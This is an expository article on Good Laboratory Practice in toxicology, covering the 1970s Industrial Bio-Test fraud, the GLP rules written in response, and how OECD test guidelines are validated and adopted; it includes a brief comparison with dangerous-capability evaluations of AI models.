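# Good Laboratory Practice as a standard for how safety tests are conducted

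## What Good Laboratory Practice governs

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for the laboratory studies that companies submit to governments as evidence on the safety of drugs, pesticides, food additives and other chemical products. The rules cover how a laboratory plans, conducts, records, checks and reports a study. They do not cover which studies a product needs or how much toxicity is acceptable. American regulators wrote their version in the late 1970s, after finding fraud and carelessness in laboratories whose results they had relied on.

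The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, maintains the international version of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) defines GLP as "a quality system concerned with the organisational process and the conditions under which" laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report non-clinical health and environmental safety studies. A quality system here means the standing arrangement of staff, written procedures and checks an organisation uses to control its work. Non-clinical studies are those that do not involve human subjects.

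### A feeding study and the people in it

Suppose a company wants to sell a new food additive. Regulators will want to know what happens to animals that eat a lot of it. A common test is to mix the additive into the feed of rats for 90 days. Several groups get different doses, and another group gets plain feed. Staff weigh the animals, measure how much they eat, watch for signs of illness and take blood. At the end they kill the rats, and a pathologist examines the organs and tissues.

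The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) answered several hundred questions from laboratories in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), published just after its rules took effect. The document divides a typical feeding study into twelve phases, eight of which begin before the rats eat any of the additive. These include writing and approving the plan, establishing what the additive is and whether it is stable, mixing it with feed, sampling the mixture, checking that the additive is spread evenly through it, quarantining the rats and assigning them to cages. An error in any of these tasks can spoil the result without showing in the final table of body weights.

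The company in this example is the sponsor, OECD's term for whoever commissions, supports or submits a study. Some sponsors use their own laboratories, while others hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a company that conducts studies for a fee. In either case, the laboratory that does the work is the test facility, which includes the people as well as the premises. The additive is the test item (FDA calls it the "test article"), and the rats, including those that get plain feed, are the test system.

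The test facility's management appoints a study director, who is responsible for the overall conduct of the study. The American regulation, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), describes this person as "the single point of study control". FDA said in 1979 that a study could not have two directors at once, though a deputy may stand in during a vacation. The study officially starts on the date the director signs the study plan (FDA's "protocol"), which sets out the aims and design, and ends when the director signs the final report. In between, the director has to make sure that the procedures are good enough to yield valid data, but does not have to watch every weighing. If part of the work happens at another site, a principal investigator can run that part on the director's behalf, but the director remains responsible for the whole study.

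The technicians who weigh the rats and draw the blood produce the raw data, meaning the original records of what they did and saw. For routine tasks they follow standard operating procedures (SOPs), the laboratory's written instructions. A quality assurance unit inspects the work during the study, compares the final report with the raw data and reports to management. Its members cannot take part in directing or conducting the study they inspect. After the study, the records and specimens go to an archive.

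The report goes to a regulator, which in this role is called the receiving authority. For a food additive, this is FDA in the United States and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in the European Union. Armstead (2026), an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reminded pesticide laboratories in *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update* that the agency's reviewers see only derived data in the final report and base their decisions on it. They have to trust that somebody has checked the averages against the notebooks. For this they rely partly on the quality assurance unit and partly on a monitoring authority, the government body that inspects laboratories for compliance. FDA both inspects laboratories and reviews their studies. In Europe the two jobs are often separate, and EFSA can ask a monitoring authority to audit a particular study, either under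 its annual audit programme or because something in the dossier looks wrong.

### The rules in force

FDA published its regulation in December 1978, and it took effect on 20 June 1979. It appears in the US Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) as 21 CFR Part 58. It applies to studies that support applications to FDA for food and colour additives, animal food additives, human and animal drugs, medical devices, biological products and electronic products. EPA has parallel rules in 40 CFR Part 160 for pesticides and 40 CFR Part 792 for industrial chemicals.

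An international group of experts developed the OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice in 1979 and 1980. The OECD Council adopted them on 12 May 1981 and replaced them with a revised text in 1997. They apply to tests of pharmaceuticals, pesticides, cosmetics, veterinary drugs, food and feed additives and industrial chemicals, whether the work is done in laboratories, greenhouses or open fields. Pesticide inspectors rarely see the rat studies that are the textbook example of GLP. Of the 70 on-site inspections that EPA carried out in the fiscal year to September 2025, 51% were at field sites and 4% at toxicology laboratories, by Armstead's figures.

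The 1981 Decision recommends the OECD Principles to governments but binds member countries to accept each other's data. Each must accept, for assessment, data that a laboratory in another member country has produced under the Principles and the OECD's agreed test methods, the Test Guidelines. Countries then write the Principles into their own law, as the European Union has done in its GLP directives. The American and OECD texts differ in vocabulary and detail, but both require one study director, an independent quality check, raw data and an archive.

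These texts are old, and attempts to replace the American one have moved slowly. In August 2016, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) proposed amending Part 58 to require "a complete quality system", which FDA's cost analysis called a GLP Quality System. The proposal never became a final rule. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) announced that FDA would withdraw it and propose a "modern quality system" instead, with a target date of August 2026. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years, as Eglovitch's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (2026) pointed out about the agenda that followed. A new proposal would change nothing in the laboratory until FDA made it a final rule.

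Other authorities have done less to revise their rules. Armstead's list of changes at EPA for 2026 included a reorganisation, new OECD requirements for inspecting information technology and a plan to update the inspection website, but no revision of the rules themselves. OECD still presents the 1997 text as current. The European Union is further along, but still at the study stage. The Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *GLP-Newsletter 2025* (2025) mentions an evaluation and impact assessment of the EU's GLP directive, running through 2025 and 2026. Meanwhile, OECD has kept the Principles usable by issuing advice on matters their drafters could hardly have foreseen, such as cloud computing.

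### Which studies fall under the rules

Whether GLP applies to a study depends on its purpose. Part 58 covers experiments, in living animals or in vitro, that are done to determine the safety of a test item and that support, or are meant to support, an application to FDA. OECD's definition of a study likewise includes the intention to submit the data to a regulator. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment on the same strain of rat, with GLP applying to only one of them.

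In May 1979, a few weeks before its GLP regulation took effect, FDA held briefings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco for about 800 people, most of them from companies and contract laboratories. Many of them asked which studies the regulation covered. One person asked whether, if a company ran a short acute test, a 90-day study and a two-year study on the same product, only the two-year study had to comply. FDA answered that all three fall under GLP, regardless of duration or complexity, if their purpose is to estimate the product's safety for a submission to the agency. But an acute test run early to pick the most promising of several candidate products is exploratory and exempt. A study of 90 days or longer is also exempt if the company means to sell the product only abroad and never to bring it before FDA.

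Range-finding studies are also exempt. Before the 90-day study, a laboratory usually runs a smaller one to learn which doses are worth testing, and FDA does not require GLP for it as long as the laboratory labels it as range-finding or preliminary. The exemption is sensible because nobody can write a detailed study plan without some idea of the dose that makes a rat ill. But some of the choices that shape a GLP study, especially the doses, therefore rest on work done outside GLP. As a safeguard, FDA requires the company to submit its exploratory safety studies with the application and identify the ones that did not follow the rules.

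The treatment of medical devices shows how narrow a meaning "safety" has here. GLP does not apply to engineering tests of whether an electromechanical device works, or whether it fails safely, because these are "functionality" tests. FDA conceded that a device's failure is a hazard to the patient, but still classed the tests as tests of reliability. GLP does cover studies of whether an implant leaches anything into the surrounding tissue. One questioner asked about an enzyme used to clean soft contact lenses. The safety studies behind the enzyme fall under GLP if people buy it to clean their lenses at home, but if the manufacturer uses it in the factory, the manufacturing rules cover measurement of the residue on the lens.

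Good Laboratory Practice also does not cover routine quality control, such as the tests that release each batch of a licensed biological product, or studies by independent scientists who publish in journals and have no sponsor with an application pending. University laboratories get no general exemption. When they conduct a study for submission, they have to comply to the same degree as industry, on the ground that the decision about the product matters just as much.

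FDA may accept a study that did not follow GLP if the applicant can show that the departures did not compromise the study's validity. The agency says that a technically bad study "can never establish absence of a safety risk", but that such a study may reveal a hazard nobody suspected.

### Conduct and scientific merit

In 1979, a hostile questioner complained that FDA had put attorneys and accountants in charge of studies by making GLP a regulation instead of a guideline, and asked how that would produce good science. FDA replied that the regulations are "process-oriented". Their purpose is to ensure that the data are valid and accurately reflect the responses of the test system. The scientific merit of a study depends on whether its design suits the question and its conclusions are sound, and FDA left that judgement to scientists.

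In the feeding study, an inspector can establish that the rats in the high-dose group ate feed containing the planned amount of additive, that the scales worked properly, and that the average weights in the report match those in the notebooks. But the study could still have been too short to detect a slow-growing tumour, or rats might break the additive down quickly while people do not. The inspection would not reveal either problem, because the laboratory followed its plan and recorded the work accurately.

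Most of FDA's other answers take the same position. The study plan does not need an extensive justification for the choice of test system. If the study calls for measuring absorption of the test item, the plan must describe how the laboratory will do so, but GLP does not itself require the measurement. The agency does not validate new study plans, though a laboratory may submit one for comment. Its investigators may want to see a pathologist's interim notes to reconstruct what happened, but "not to second-guess the scientific process".

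OECD similarly calls GLP "a managerial concept". Under the 1981 Decision, a country must accept a compliant study from abroad for assessment, but it can interpret the results in its own way and decide which data to require. Those decisions can change while the rules for conducting studies stay the same. In September 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug regulations, to make clear that methods such as human cell cultures and computer models can support the safety of a drug before human trials. That rule concerns which tests are acceptable, not how carefully a laboratory must keep its records.

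The line between a study's conduct and its scientific merit is not always clear. GLP requires laboratories to check feed and water for contaminants that could reasonably be expected to interfere with the study, and deciding which ones those are takes a toxicologist's judgement. By 1979 FDA had recent examples of such contamination in studies of the wood preservative pentachlorophenol and the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol, where the feed contained varying amounts of pentachlorophenol and of oestrogenic activity. The results were erratic, the control groups could not compensate for the contamination, and the studies were worthless. A rule about conduct can prevent scientific failures like these, which come from faulty materials or execution. It does much less to prevent a poor choice of species or endpoint, and toxicologists still disagree about how much weight compliance deserves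 when the design itself is in doubt.

Experts on artificial intelligence have a similar disagreement about dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon. Testers might ask the model about handling a pathogen, or give it software tools and a practice network to break into, and then score what it does. Experts disagree about which tasks fairly represent the real danger, how hard testers should work to draw out a model's best performance, and what score should cause alarm. A standard for conduct would not settle these questions, but much of its appeal is that testers could adopt it before anyone agrees on the right tests. It could require them to record their plan beforehand, identify exactly which model they tested and with which tools, and keep the original outputs. People who disagree about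 what a result means could then at least check that the test was carried out as reported.

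## The laboratory frauds of the 1970s and the rules written in response

Until the mid-1970s, American regulators judged a safety study mainly by its final report. They had no binding rules on how laboratories should do the work and seldom checked a report against the records behind it. That changed after FDA inspectors found serious problems at several toxicology laboratories, the largest of which was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract research organisation in Northbrook, Illinois.

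### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Joseph Calandra, a professor at Northwestern University, founded IBT in 1953, and it conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies over the next 25 years. Nearly half supported federal registrations of products ranging from insecticides and drugs to colouring for ice cream. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, put IBT's share at 35 to 40% of all tests by private laboratories in the United States. The figure goes back to *Faking It* (Schneider, 1983), a magazine investigation that drew on grand jury testimony. Schneider did not say whose estimate it was, and applied it to all toxicology tests in the country. IBT's clients included most of the big chemical and drug companies, the Pentagon and FDA itself, which paid just over $400,000 for four tests in 1974.

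Technicians called one of IBT's large animal rooms the Swamp. In 1970 the laboratory had installed an automatic system there to fill the drinking bottles and flush away waste. Faulty nozzles sprayed a cold mist over the cages, and water stood four inches deep on the floor. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs and rats died of exposure. During one two-year feeding study of more than 200 animals, mortality in the Swamp reached 80%. Escaped laboratory animals bred with wild ones and gnawed the feet of caged rats. Staff hunted the loose animals with squeeze bottles of chloroform. On one hunt the fumes killed about 50 caged mice in a Pentagon study of irradiated beef, but the study continued.

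Many animals were left dead in their cages until they were too decomposed for a pathologist to examine. Technicians recorded them as "TBD/TDA", short for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal". Nobody could then tell whether the test item had killed them, which the study was supposed to find out.

IBT's managers filled the gaps with invented data. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, worked on studies of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), insulating chemicals that Monsanto sold for transformers, paints and many other products. Smith later testified that for some intervals nobody had weighed the rats. He plotted the weights he could find, and said he watched Paul Wright, the head of rat toxicology, make up the rest "out of his head".

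In a study of the arthritis drug naproxen for Syntex, IBT never did the final blood and urine tests. Smith left those tables blank and refused to sign the report. His copy of the finished report had numbers in the tables and his name on the signature page. IBT's pathologist, Donovan Gordon, had attributed stomach lesions to anaemia caused by the drug. The invented blood values were normal, which misled him into changing his conclusion and describing the lesions as common in laboratory rats.

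In two mouse studies of pesticides made by Chemagro, IBT was supposed to feed the mice for 18 months. It killed them after 14 months and did not tell Chemagro until five years later. So many mice had died during the studies that Wright ordered 1,000 new ones and told the technician to leave them out of the records. The studies also needed a control group fed a known carcinogen, to show that these mice could develop cancer, but too few of that group survived. According to Smith, IBT substituted mice from another client's study, in which technicians had painted the carcinogen benzidine on the animals' skin, and converted the painted amount into an equivalent dose in feed.

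Much of this comes from grand jury testimony, which defence lawyers had no chance to cross-examine. The accused said they were innocent and that federal agents had bullied witnesses. But the FDA had also seen the records. In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, picked out the naproxen report in a random spot check and noticed that none of the rats had developed cancer, though some always do in a study of that length. When Gross examined the raw data in Northbrook, he found rats listed as dead in one section and alive in another. Federal investigators said IBT then shredded much of its raw data, including the records for the herbicide 2,4-D.

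In May 1981 a federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two other managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank, for defrauding clients and the government. The trial began in Chicago in April 1983, and Wright, Keplinger and Plank were found guilty. EPA (1983) dates the verdicts to 21 October, while Rosner and Markowitz date them to August. An appeals court upheld the convictions in October 1985.

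### The audit of IBT's studies

EPA, FDA and the Canadian and Swedish authorities spent years working out which of their decisions relied on IBT's work. By Schneider's account, they found that companies had used more than 10,000 IBT studies to register products in the United States. They considered nearly 2,000 of these primary research, mostly on 325 insecticides and herbicides, and American and Canadian scientists declared the vast majority invalid. According to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article hostile to EPA, a meeting transcript shows that the agency accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid.

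According to EPA's summary of the programme, reviewers decided whether a study was "invalid" by checking whether the raw data supported the information in the final report. A study could therefore fail because someone had made up the results or because the records were missing. From April 1982, EPA also stopped reviewing studies that companies had initially chosen not to audit, and presumed that they needed replacing. It also did not review a study if the company named a replacement and agreed to have the original considered invalid. The number of invalid studies is thus a poor measure of how many were fraudulent, but it shows how much evidence regulators had lost.

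Most of the products stayed on sale in the meantime. In 1980 EPA lifted its moratorium on registration decisions, except where a decision depended on a valid IBT study. Environmental Law Reporter (1982) quoted a complaint by the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council that about 200 pesticides registered on the basis of IBT studies were still in use and that the public could not see the studies.

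The repeat tests gave mixed results. New mouse studies of the two Chemagro pesticides satisfied EPA's toxicologists, and Syntex repeated its rat study and kept selling naproxen. But IBT had declared the insecticide toxaphene harmless, and in 1979 the National Cancer Institute found that it caused liver cancer in rats. Canada removed six pesticides from the market because their makers chose not to repeat the studies. A fraudulent study left a product's safety unknown, so regulators could not assume the product was either safe or dangerous.

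### Searle and the Senate hearings

Besides contract laboratories, FDA inspected G.D. Searle, a large drug manufacturer. *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, 2026) cites Searle and IBT as the two notable cases of systematic misconduct, which became public through hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy held in Congress. The hearings began about nine months before Gross first visited IBT and at first dealt with falsified research in the drug industry. In January 1976, EPA officials admitted that they were finding the same kind of research in their own files. The Searle case never reached a criminal trial because prosecutors in Chicago failed to obtain an indictment in 1980.

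Inspections in these years turned up many other faults. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development*, a review article, lists laboratories that borrowed blood data from another study to serve as a control group, left out what they found when they dissected the animals, or changed raw data to suit the final report. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh add poor planning, untrained staff and bad equipment. Many of these faults could have come from carelessness, but a regulator who has only the final report cannot easily tell carelessness from dishonesty. In either case, the regulator needs records good enough to show what happened.

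### From FDA's proposal to EPA's standards

According to *Beyond Good Laboratory Practice* (Le Vitt, 1992), the name Good Laboratory Practice first appeared in regulation in New Zealand, where a 1972 law set conditions for planning, performing and recording studies. FDA published its own proposal on 19 November 1976, seven months after Gross's first visit to IBT. It began a programme of laboratory inspections the same year, before it issued the final rule in December 1978. The rule took effect in June 1979.

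OECD set up its expert group in 1978, before the American rule was final. OECD (1998) records that the United States led the group, 17 countries took part, and the group based its work on FDA's 1976 text. The group also had a commercial purpose. If countries could trust each other's data, companies would not have to repeat tests, and differences between national rules would not become trade barriers. The OECD Council adopted the Principles in May 1981, eight days after the indictment in the IBT case.

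EPA published draft standards in 1979 and 1980 and announced the final ones on 1 November 1983, more than four years after FDA's rule took effect. In its press release, EPA said it had proposed the standards because of the allegations against IBT.

### Abuses and the provisions aimed at them

Much of the regulation seems written to prevent abuses that had already occurred. The table pairs abuses at IBT with the provisions that address them. It draws on the OECD text and on FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a later proposal that went through the original rule section by section.

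| What happened at IBT | Provision aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Nobody weighed the rats at some intervals, and a manager made up the numbers | The laboratory must keep raw data, and the study director must ensure that staff record all experimental data accurately |
| Staff replaced dead animals without a record | The study director must ensure that staff record unforeseen events |
| Studies ended four months early | The study director must approve amendments to the study plan |
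| The watering system flooded an animal room | Animal rooms must be suitable, and written procedures must cover equipment failure |
| Some rats ate the wrong compound | The laboratory must record the receipt, use and disposal of the test item |
| The final report did not match the records | A quality assurance unit monitors the study, and FDA audits reports against the data |
| A technician's name appeared on a report he had refused to sign | The study director signs the final report and is responsible for the study |
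| IBT shredded raw data | The laboratory must archive its records so that inspectors can retrieve them |

These provisions made a false study harder to produce and gave inspectors more ways to detect one, though they did not make fraud impossible. Wright could have invented a page of dated weighing records as well as the weights themselves. But those records would have had to agree with the feed records, the deaths and the entries of other technicians, and an inspector could have asked those technicians about them.

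Internal quality assurance was the weakest of these safeguards in a laboratory like IBT, because the unit would have reported to the managers who were running the fraud. Calandra set up an audit group a week after Gross's first visit. The grand jury charged that the group's audit of the Chemagro studies showed them to be false, and that the defendants hid the result from the client until July 1977. An honest internal audit would have achieved little there without outside inspectors, so FDA's rule also gave the agency a procedure for disqualifying a laboratory, which allowed it to refuse to rely on the laboratory's studies.

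### Pressure from the client

The rules did much less to limit the influence of the companies that paid for the studies. Monsanto was IBT's largest customer, and Wright had worked there before he joined IBT in 1971. He returned to Monsanto in October 1972 as manager of toxicology, while studies he had supervised at IBT were still running.

One of them tested trichlorocarbanilide (TCC), an antibacterial agent Monsanto sold for deodorant soap. FDA suspected that TCC damaged the testicles of rats. Gordon, the pathologist, found lesions at the medium and high doses and later concluded that the low dose caused them too. William Ribelin, an outside pathologist hired by Monsanto, agreed with him. Gordon testified that Wright and Calandra pressed him to blame age, stress or the condition of the rats, and that when he refused, Calandra said he would remove the findings and report that the tissue had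 decomposed too far to evaluate. Gordon signed the report in February 1976. He told the grand jury he did so because he did not want to leave IBT then. Monsanto sent the report to FDA in May, with a date that made it look two years old. The agency eventually approved higher levels of TCC in some soaps.

GLP might have helped with TCC, because an inspector who had the slides and Gordon's notes could have seen that the tissue was fit to examine. It would have helped less with the report on Aroclor 1254, one of Monsanto's PCB products. In 1975 Calandra sent Monsanto a draft that described the product as "slightly tumorigenic". George Levinskas, Monsanto's manager of environmental assessment and toxicology, asked him to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra did. Such a change can leave every number in a report intact, so an inspector comparing the tables with the raw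 data would find nothing wrong. Deciding which phrase fits the tumour counts takes scientific judgement, which FDA had said its GLP rules were not meant to supply.

The rules did not stop a sponsor from seeking a more favorable result. When an early PCB study showed thin eggshells and effects on hatching, Monsanto arranged for IBT to repeat some of the work with new samples, "to arrive at better conclusions". There can be good scientific reasons to repeat a study with purer material. GLP governs how the laboratory conducts the second study, but not the sponsor's motive for ordering it. The sponsor also still chooses and pays the laboratory. A Justice Department investigator told Schneider that IBT had grown so large because companies knew they would get the results they wanted there.

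How much Monsanto knew is in dispute. Rosner and Markowitz quote an internal memo about a July 1977 meeting at which IBT's president conceded that the problems in Monsanto's rodent studies probably amounted to fraud. They also quote FDA and EPA inspectors who examined two other Monsanto studies in early 1978 and found strong indications that the company had known of deficiencies before it submitted the reports. Monsanto maintained that Wright was innocent and spent $1.4 million on his legal defence. Both historians have testified as expert witnesses against Monsanto in PCB lawsuits, so their selection of documents may be one-sided, but the quotations from the inspectors are hard to dismiss.

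Other clients look more like victims. Chemagro did not know that its studies had ended early. A Syntex toxicologist complained to Calandra in 1971 that regulators would reject the naproxen report and asked him to correct it. Six companies sued IBT and its parent, Nalco Chemical, for breach of contract, and all settled. The rules suit this kind of client better. FDA's regulation has a section on sponsors that suspend or dismiss a laboratory, but none on laboratories whose sponsors want a different conclusion. Keeping quality assurance staff out of the study does not make the laboratory independent of its customer. Rosner and Markowitz conclude that the interests of industry and public health still conflicted after the rules came in.

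### How common the problems had been

By 1984 FDA had a milder view of the industry. It said it had lacked complete information in 1976 about how severe and widespread the deficiencies were, and now believed the early problems "were the exception rather than the rule". Of the inspection reports it had evaluated since 1976, 72% showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant ones that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones that it had to correct by a deadline. The agency had evaluated 710 reports by the end of fiscal year 1982.

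FDA used these results to argue for lighter rules. A review team recommended changes to 36 provisions while the government was trying to reduce the burden of regulation generally. The proposal would have ended the quality assurance unit's routine status reports to management and let the unit choose which phases of a study to inspect, instead of inspecting every phase on a rigid schedule. FDA issued the final version in 1987. Several commenters objected that laboratories would gain nothing from the changes while EPA kept its stricter standards.

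The inspection figures are good evidence that most laboratories could comply with GLP. They are weaker evidence about the years before 1976, because FDA collected them after the scandal, from laboratories that knew what inspectors would look for. They also count inspections rather than studies, so a small laboratory with tidy records could improve the percentages as much as a large one. Yet IBT alone, if Schneider's estimate is right, had conducted more than a third of the country's toxicology tests.

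## How the tests themselves are defined and accepted across borders

The rules that regulators wrote after the IBT scandal require a laboratory to keep an honest record of its feeding study. Other bodies decide, under other instruments, how many rats the study needs and whether a company has to do it. The international system depends on keeping these decisions separate.

### Four layers of decisions

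National law determines the data requirements, which are the studies a company must submit before it can sell a product. If the maker of the food additive wants to sell it in two countries, one might require a 90-day feeding study and the other might also require a two-year study. OECD has no power to make them agree. It decided in 1982 that before a new chemical goes on sale, member countries should have enough information to make a meaningful assessment of its hazards, but it regards the data requirements themselves as a matter for national authorities.

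The countries have largely agreed on how to perform a study once it is required. Officials from OECD member countries negotiate the Test Guidelines, which describe the methods. GLP governs how the laboratory carries out a method, and the national monitoring authority checks that the laboratory complies.

The receiving authority interprets the results. If the high-dose rats have heavier livers than the controls, the agency's toxicologists decide whether that is damage or a harmless adaptation, and what it implies for people who eat far less of the additive.

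A complaint about a study has to go to whoever controls the part being criticized. Someone who thinks 90 days is too short to detect cancer would need to raise this with the government that did not require a longer study. If ten rats of each sex are too few to reveal a rare effect, the countries at the OECD would have to change the test method. A GLP inspector deals only with faults in how the study was carried out, such as a missed weighing in the sixth week.

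The European Union has its own regulation on test methods, which the European Commission amends to include new and corrected OECD guidelines. This makes the methods part of EU law, but other laws determine which companies have to use them.

### What the guideline for a 90-day study fixes

The Test Guideline for the additive study is No. 408, OECD's *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025). The rat is the preferred species, and a laboratory that uses another rodent must justify the choice in detail. The animals should be healthy young adults of a common laboratory strain, and dosing should begin before they are nine weeks old. At the start, no animal's weight should differ by more than 20% from the average for its sex.

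Each dose group needs at least ten males and ten females. There must be at least three dose levels and a control group, so a full study uses about 80 rats. A laboratory can use a single dose level if 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day produces no harmful effects and none are expected based on related chemicals, unless human exposure calls for a higher dose. The rats get the test item every day for at least 90 days, by stomach tube or in their feed or drinking water.

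No. 408 also specifies what the staff must look for. They check for dead and dying animals twice a day, and once a week they take each rat out of its cage to examine it more closely. From the eleventh week they test its grip, movement and reactions to stimuli, unless other data make this unnecessary. Blood tests at the end cover the blood cells, the liver and kidneys, and three hormones that show whether the thyroid is working normally. The pathologist then examines several dozen organs and tissues under the microscope, but for the middle and low doses needs to examine only those tissues that show changes in the high-dose animals.

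The table sets some of these requirements beside what GLP adds to the same study.

| Part of the study | Test Guideline No. 408 | GLP |
|---|---|---|
| Design | At least three dose levels and a control group, for at least 90 days | The study director signs a study plan before work starts and approves any intended change |
| Test item in the feed | The laboratory determines whether it is stable and evenly mixed, and reports the concentration achieved | The laboratory accounts for what it used and keeps a sample of each batch |
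| Body weight | Staff weigh every animal at least once a week | The original record of each weighing remains available for checking |
| Organs and tissues | The pathologist examines all preserved tissues from the control and high-dose groups | The slides and the pathologist's signed findings go to the archive |
| Report | It includes data for individual animals and the reasons for choosing the doses | It includes a statement of compliance by the study director and one by quality assurance |

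IBT's naproxen study could have breached both standards, since leaving out the final blood tests would breach Test Guideline No. 408 and inventing the results would breach GLP. A laboratory can also meet only one of the standards. It might keep perfect records of a study with five rats in each group, which is too few for No. 408, or use enough rats but lose the notebooks, which would breach GLP.

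Guideline No. 408 leaves much to scientific judgement. The highest dose should cause toxicity but not death or severe suffering, and laboratories have to estimate that dose from earlier studies. The guideline describes two- to fourfold steps between doses as "frequently optimal", without requiring them. It calls for an "appropriate and generally acceptable" statistical method but does not name one. Blinding is optional, though the report must state whether it was used. Two competent laboratories could therefore follow the guideline and design noticeably different studies.

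### How a method becomes a guideline

No. 408 dates from 1981, but a new method must now be validated first. The guideline's glossary defines validation as a process that shows how a method works, what its limits are, and whether it is reliable and relevant for a particular purpose. A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated in the same laboratory and in others, and relevant if that answer bears on the effect regulators care about, such as cancer or allergy in people.

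The developers first settle the procedure in their own laboratory and test the same chemicals repeatedly to see how much the results vary. They then pass the written procedure to another laboratory. If its staff cannot get the method to work, the instructions may omit something the developers did from habit. The next stage is usually a ring trial, in which a coordinator sends coded samples to at least three laboratories. The staff do not know which chemicals they are testing, so they cannot adjust a doubtful result to fit what they expect. The coordinator compares the laboratories' results with each other and with existing data on the chemicals from animals or people.

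Reliability is easier to establish than relevance, because several laboratories can agree closely on results that have little bearing on human health. To judge relevance, scientists need trustworthy results to compare with those of the new method, and for many effects the best available come from an older animal test with its own weaknesses. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* sets out principles for validating tests. They were meant for biological tests, though OECD considers that they may also suit other methods.

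A validated method becomes a Test Guideline only when the countries agree to adopt it. The Working Party of the National Coordinators of the Test Guidelines Programme negotiates this and meets once a year, usually in April. According to OECD, the coordinators represent regulatory authorities and nominate experts to work on the drafts. Industry, environmental groups and animal-protection groups also contribute. The coordinators decide by consensus, so a few doubtful governments can hold up a method that most of the others want. Since 2018 an OECD committee has been able to amend the set of guidelines without going back to the Council each time, because the changes are technical.

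One recent method tests whether a chemical switches on or off the human glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the hormone cortisol. The laboratory uses cells with an added gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The gene becomes active when the receptor does. France and Canada proposed the project, according to OECD's *Draft Test Guideline on stably transfected human glucocorticoid receptor transcriptional activation assay* (2025). The public could comment on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 5 February 2026, and OECD published the finished guideline in July 2026.

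Other methods have taken longer. A test that uses human liver cells to show whether a chemical increases production of certain enzymes was delayed by the need for further comparisons between laboratories, this time with chemicals that were not drugs. The project resumed in autumn 2025, according to OECD's *Commenting round on the draft Test Guideline on the Determination of CYP* (2025), and the guideline came out in 2026. ToxTracker, a stem-cell test for DNA damage, had been on the programme's workplan since 2017. EFSA (2025) still listed it as in preparation, with a second round of comments to come, and it became a guideline in 2026. ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal-protection groups that takes part in the programme, says projects typically stay on the workplan for one to three years, which would make ToxTracker's nine years unusual. The typical period does not include the work developers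 do before a project joins the workplan.

Methods sometimes fail when other laboratories try them, and it is better to find this out in a ring trial before governments have bound themselves to accept the results. Some people who want to replace animal tests sooner have suggested making ring trials optional. The trials are expensive, and they may seem unnecessary for a method that has worked well in one laboratory for years. However, the laboratory work is not always the slowest part of the process. The experimental phase for a fish toxicity test that uses gill cells lasted less than two years, from 2015 to 2016, but OECD did not adopt the method until 2021.

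### The present set of guidelines

In 2025 the OECD counted over 160 Test Guidelines. They cover the physical and chemical properties of substances, effects on health and wildlife, how chemicals break down or accumulate in the environment, and pesticide residues. The OECD amends the set almost every year and sometimes removes methods, including seven in 2012.

On 25 June 2025 the OECD announced 56 updates to its test guidelines. *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025) lists those that ICAPO had supported, along with seven changes to animal tests. Many of the updates were small. For instance, two guidelines on skin damage dropped a human skin model that is no longer sold, and another guideline got better instructions for borderline results. The seven animal tests, including No. 408, now give laboratories the option of keeping tissue samples for omics,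 the large-scale analysis of molecules such as proteins or the products of genes. Slankster-Schmierer doubted that this would necessarily reduce the use of animals.

The 2026 changes included at least five new guidelines. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) lists the receptor test, the liver-cell test and ToxTracker. *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports two more, one of which, No. 127, is for measuring how much dust a powder gives off. OECD also added two methods, one of which uses no serum from calf foetuses, to an existing guideline on skin allergy.

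The GLP Principles have had one full revision since 1981, while Test Guideline No. 408 alone has changed three times, in 1998, 2018 and 2025. Because test methods and the rules for conducting studies are in separate documents, toxicologists could add hormone measurements to the rat study without revising the rules on archives.

### Validation and GLP

According to the OECD's published answers to common questions, a laboratory does not have to follow GLP when it validates a method for use in a GLP study, unless national regulations require it.

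A laboratory must validate the methods it uses within a study, a process separate from the ring trials behind a new Test Guideline. In a feeding study, for example, before relying on a method to measure how much additive is in a sample of feed, a chemist has to find out how accurate it is, how small an amount it can detect, and whether it gives the same reading twice. This work can take place outside GLP, but the laboratory must record the data accurately and keep them, because an inspector may need them to reconstruct the study. The validation can continue after the study begins, but it must be complete before anyone treats the results as valid.

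Some OECD Test Guidelines refer to free calculation programs that laboratories can download from OECD's website. Outside developers wrote these programs, and OECD has not validated or approved them. A laboratory that uses one in a GLP study must have evidence that it works for its purpose, even though a Test Guideline refers to it. If the developer has no such evidence, the laboratory must validate the program itself.

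### Mutual Acceptance of Data

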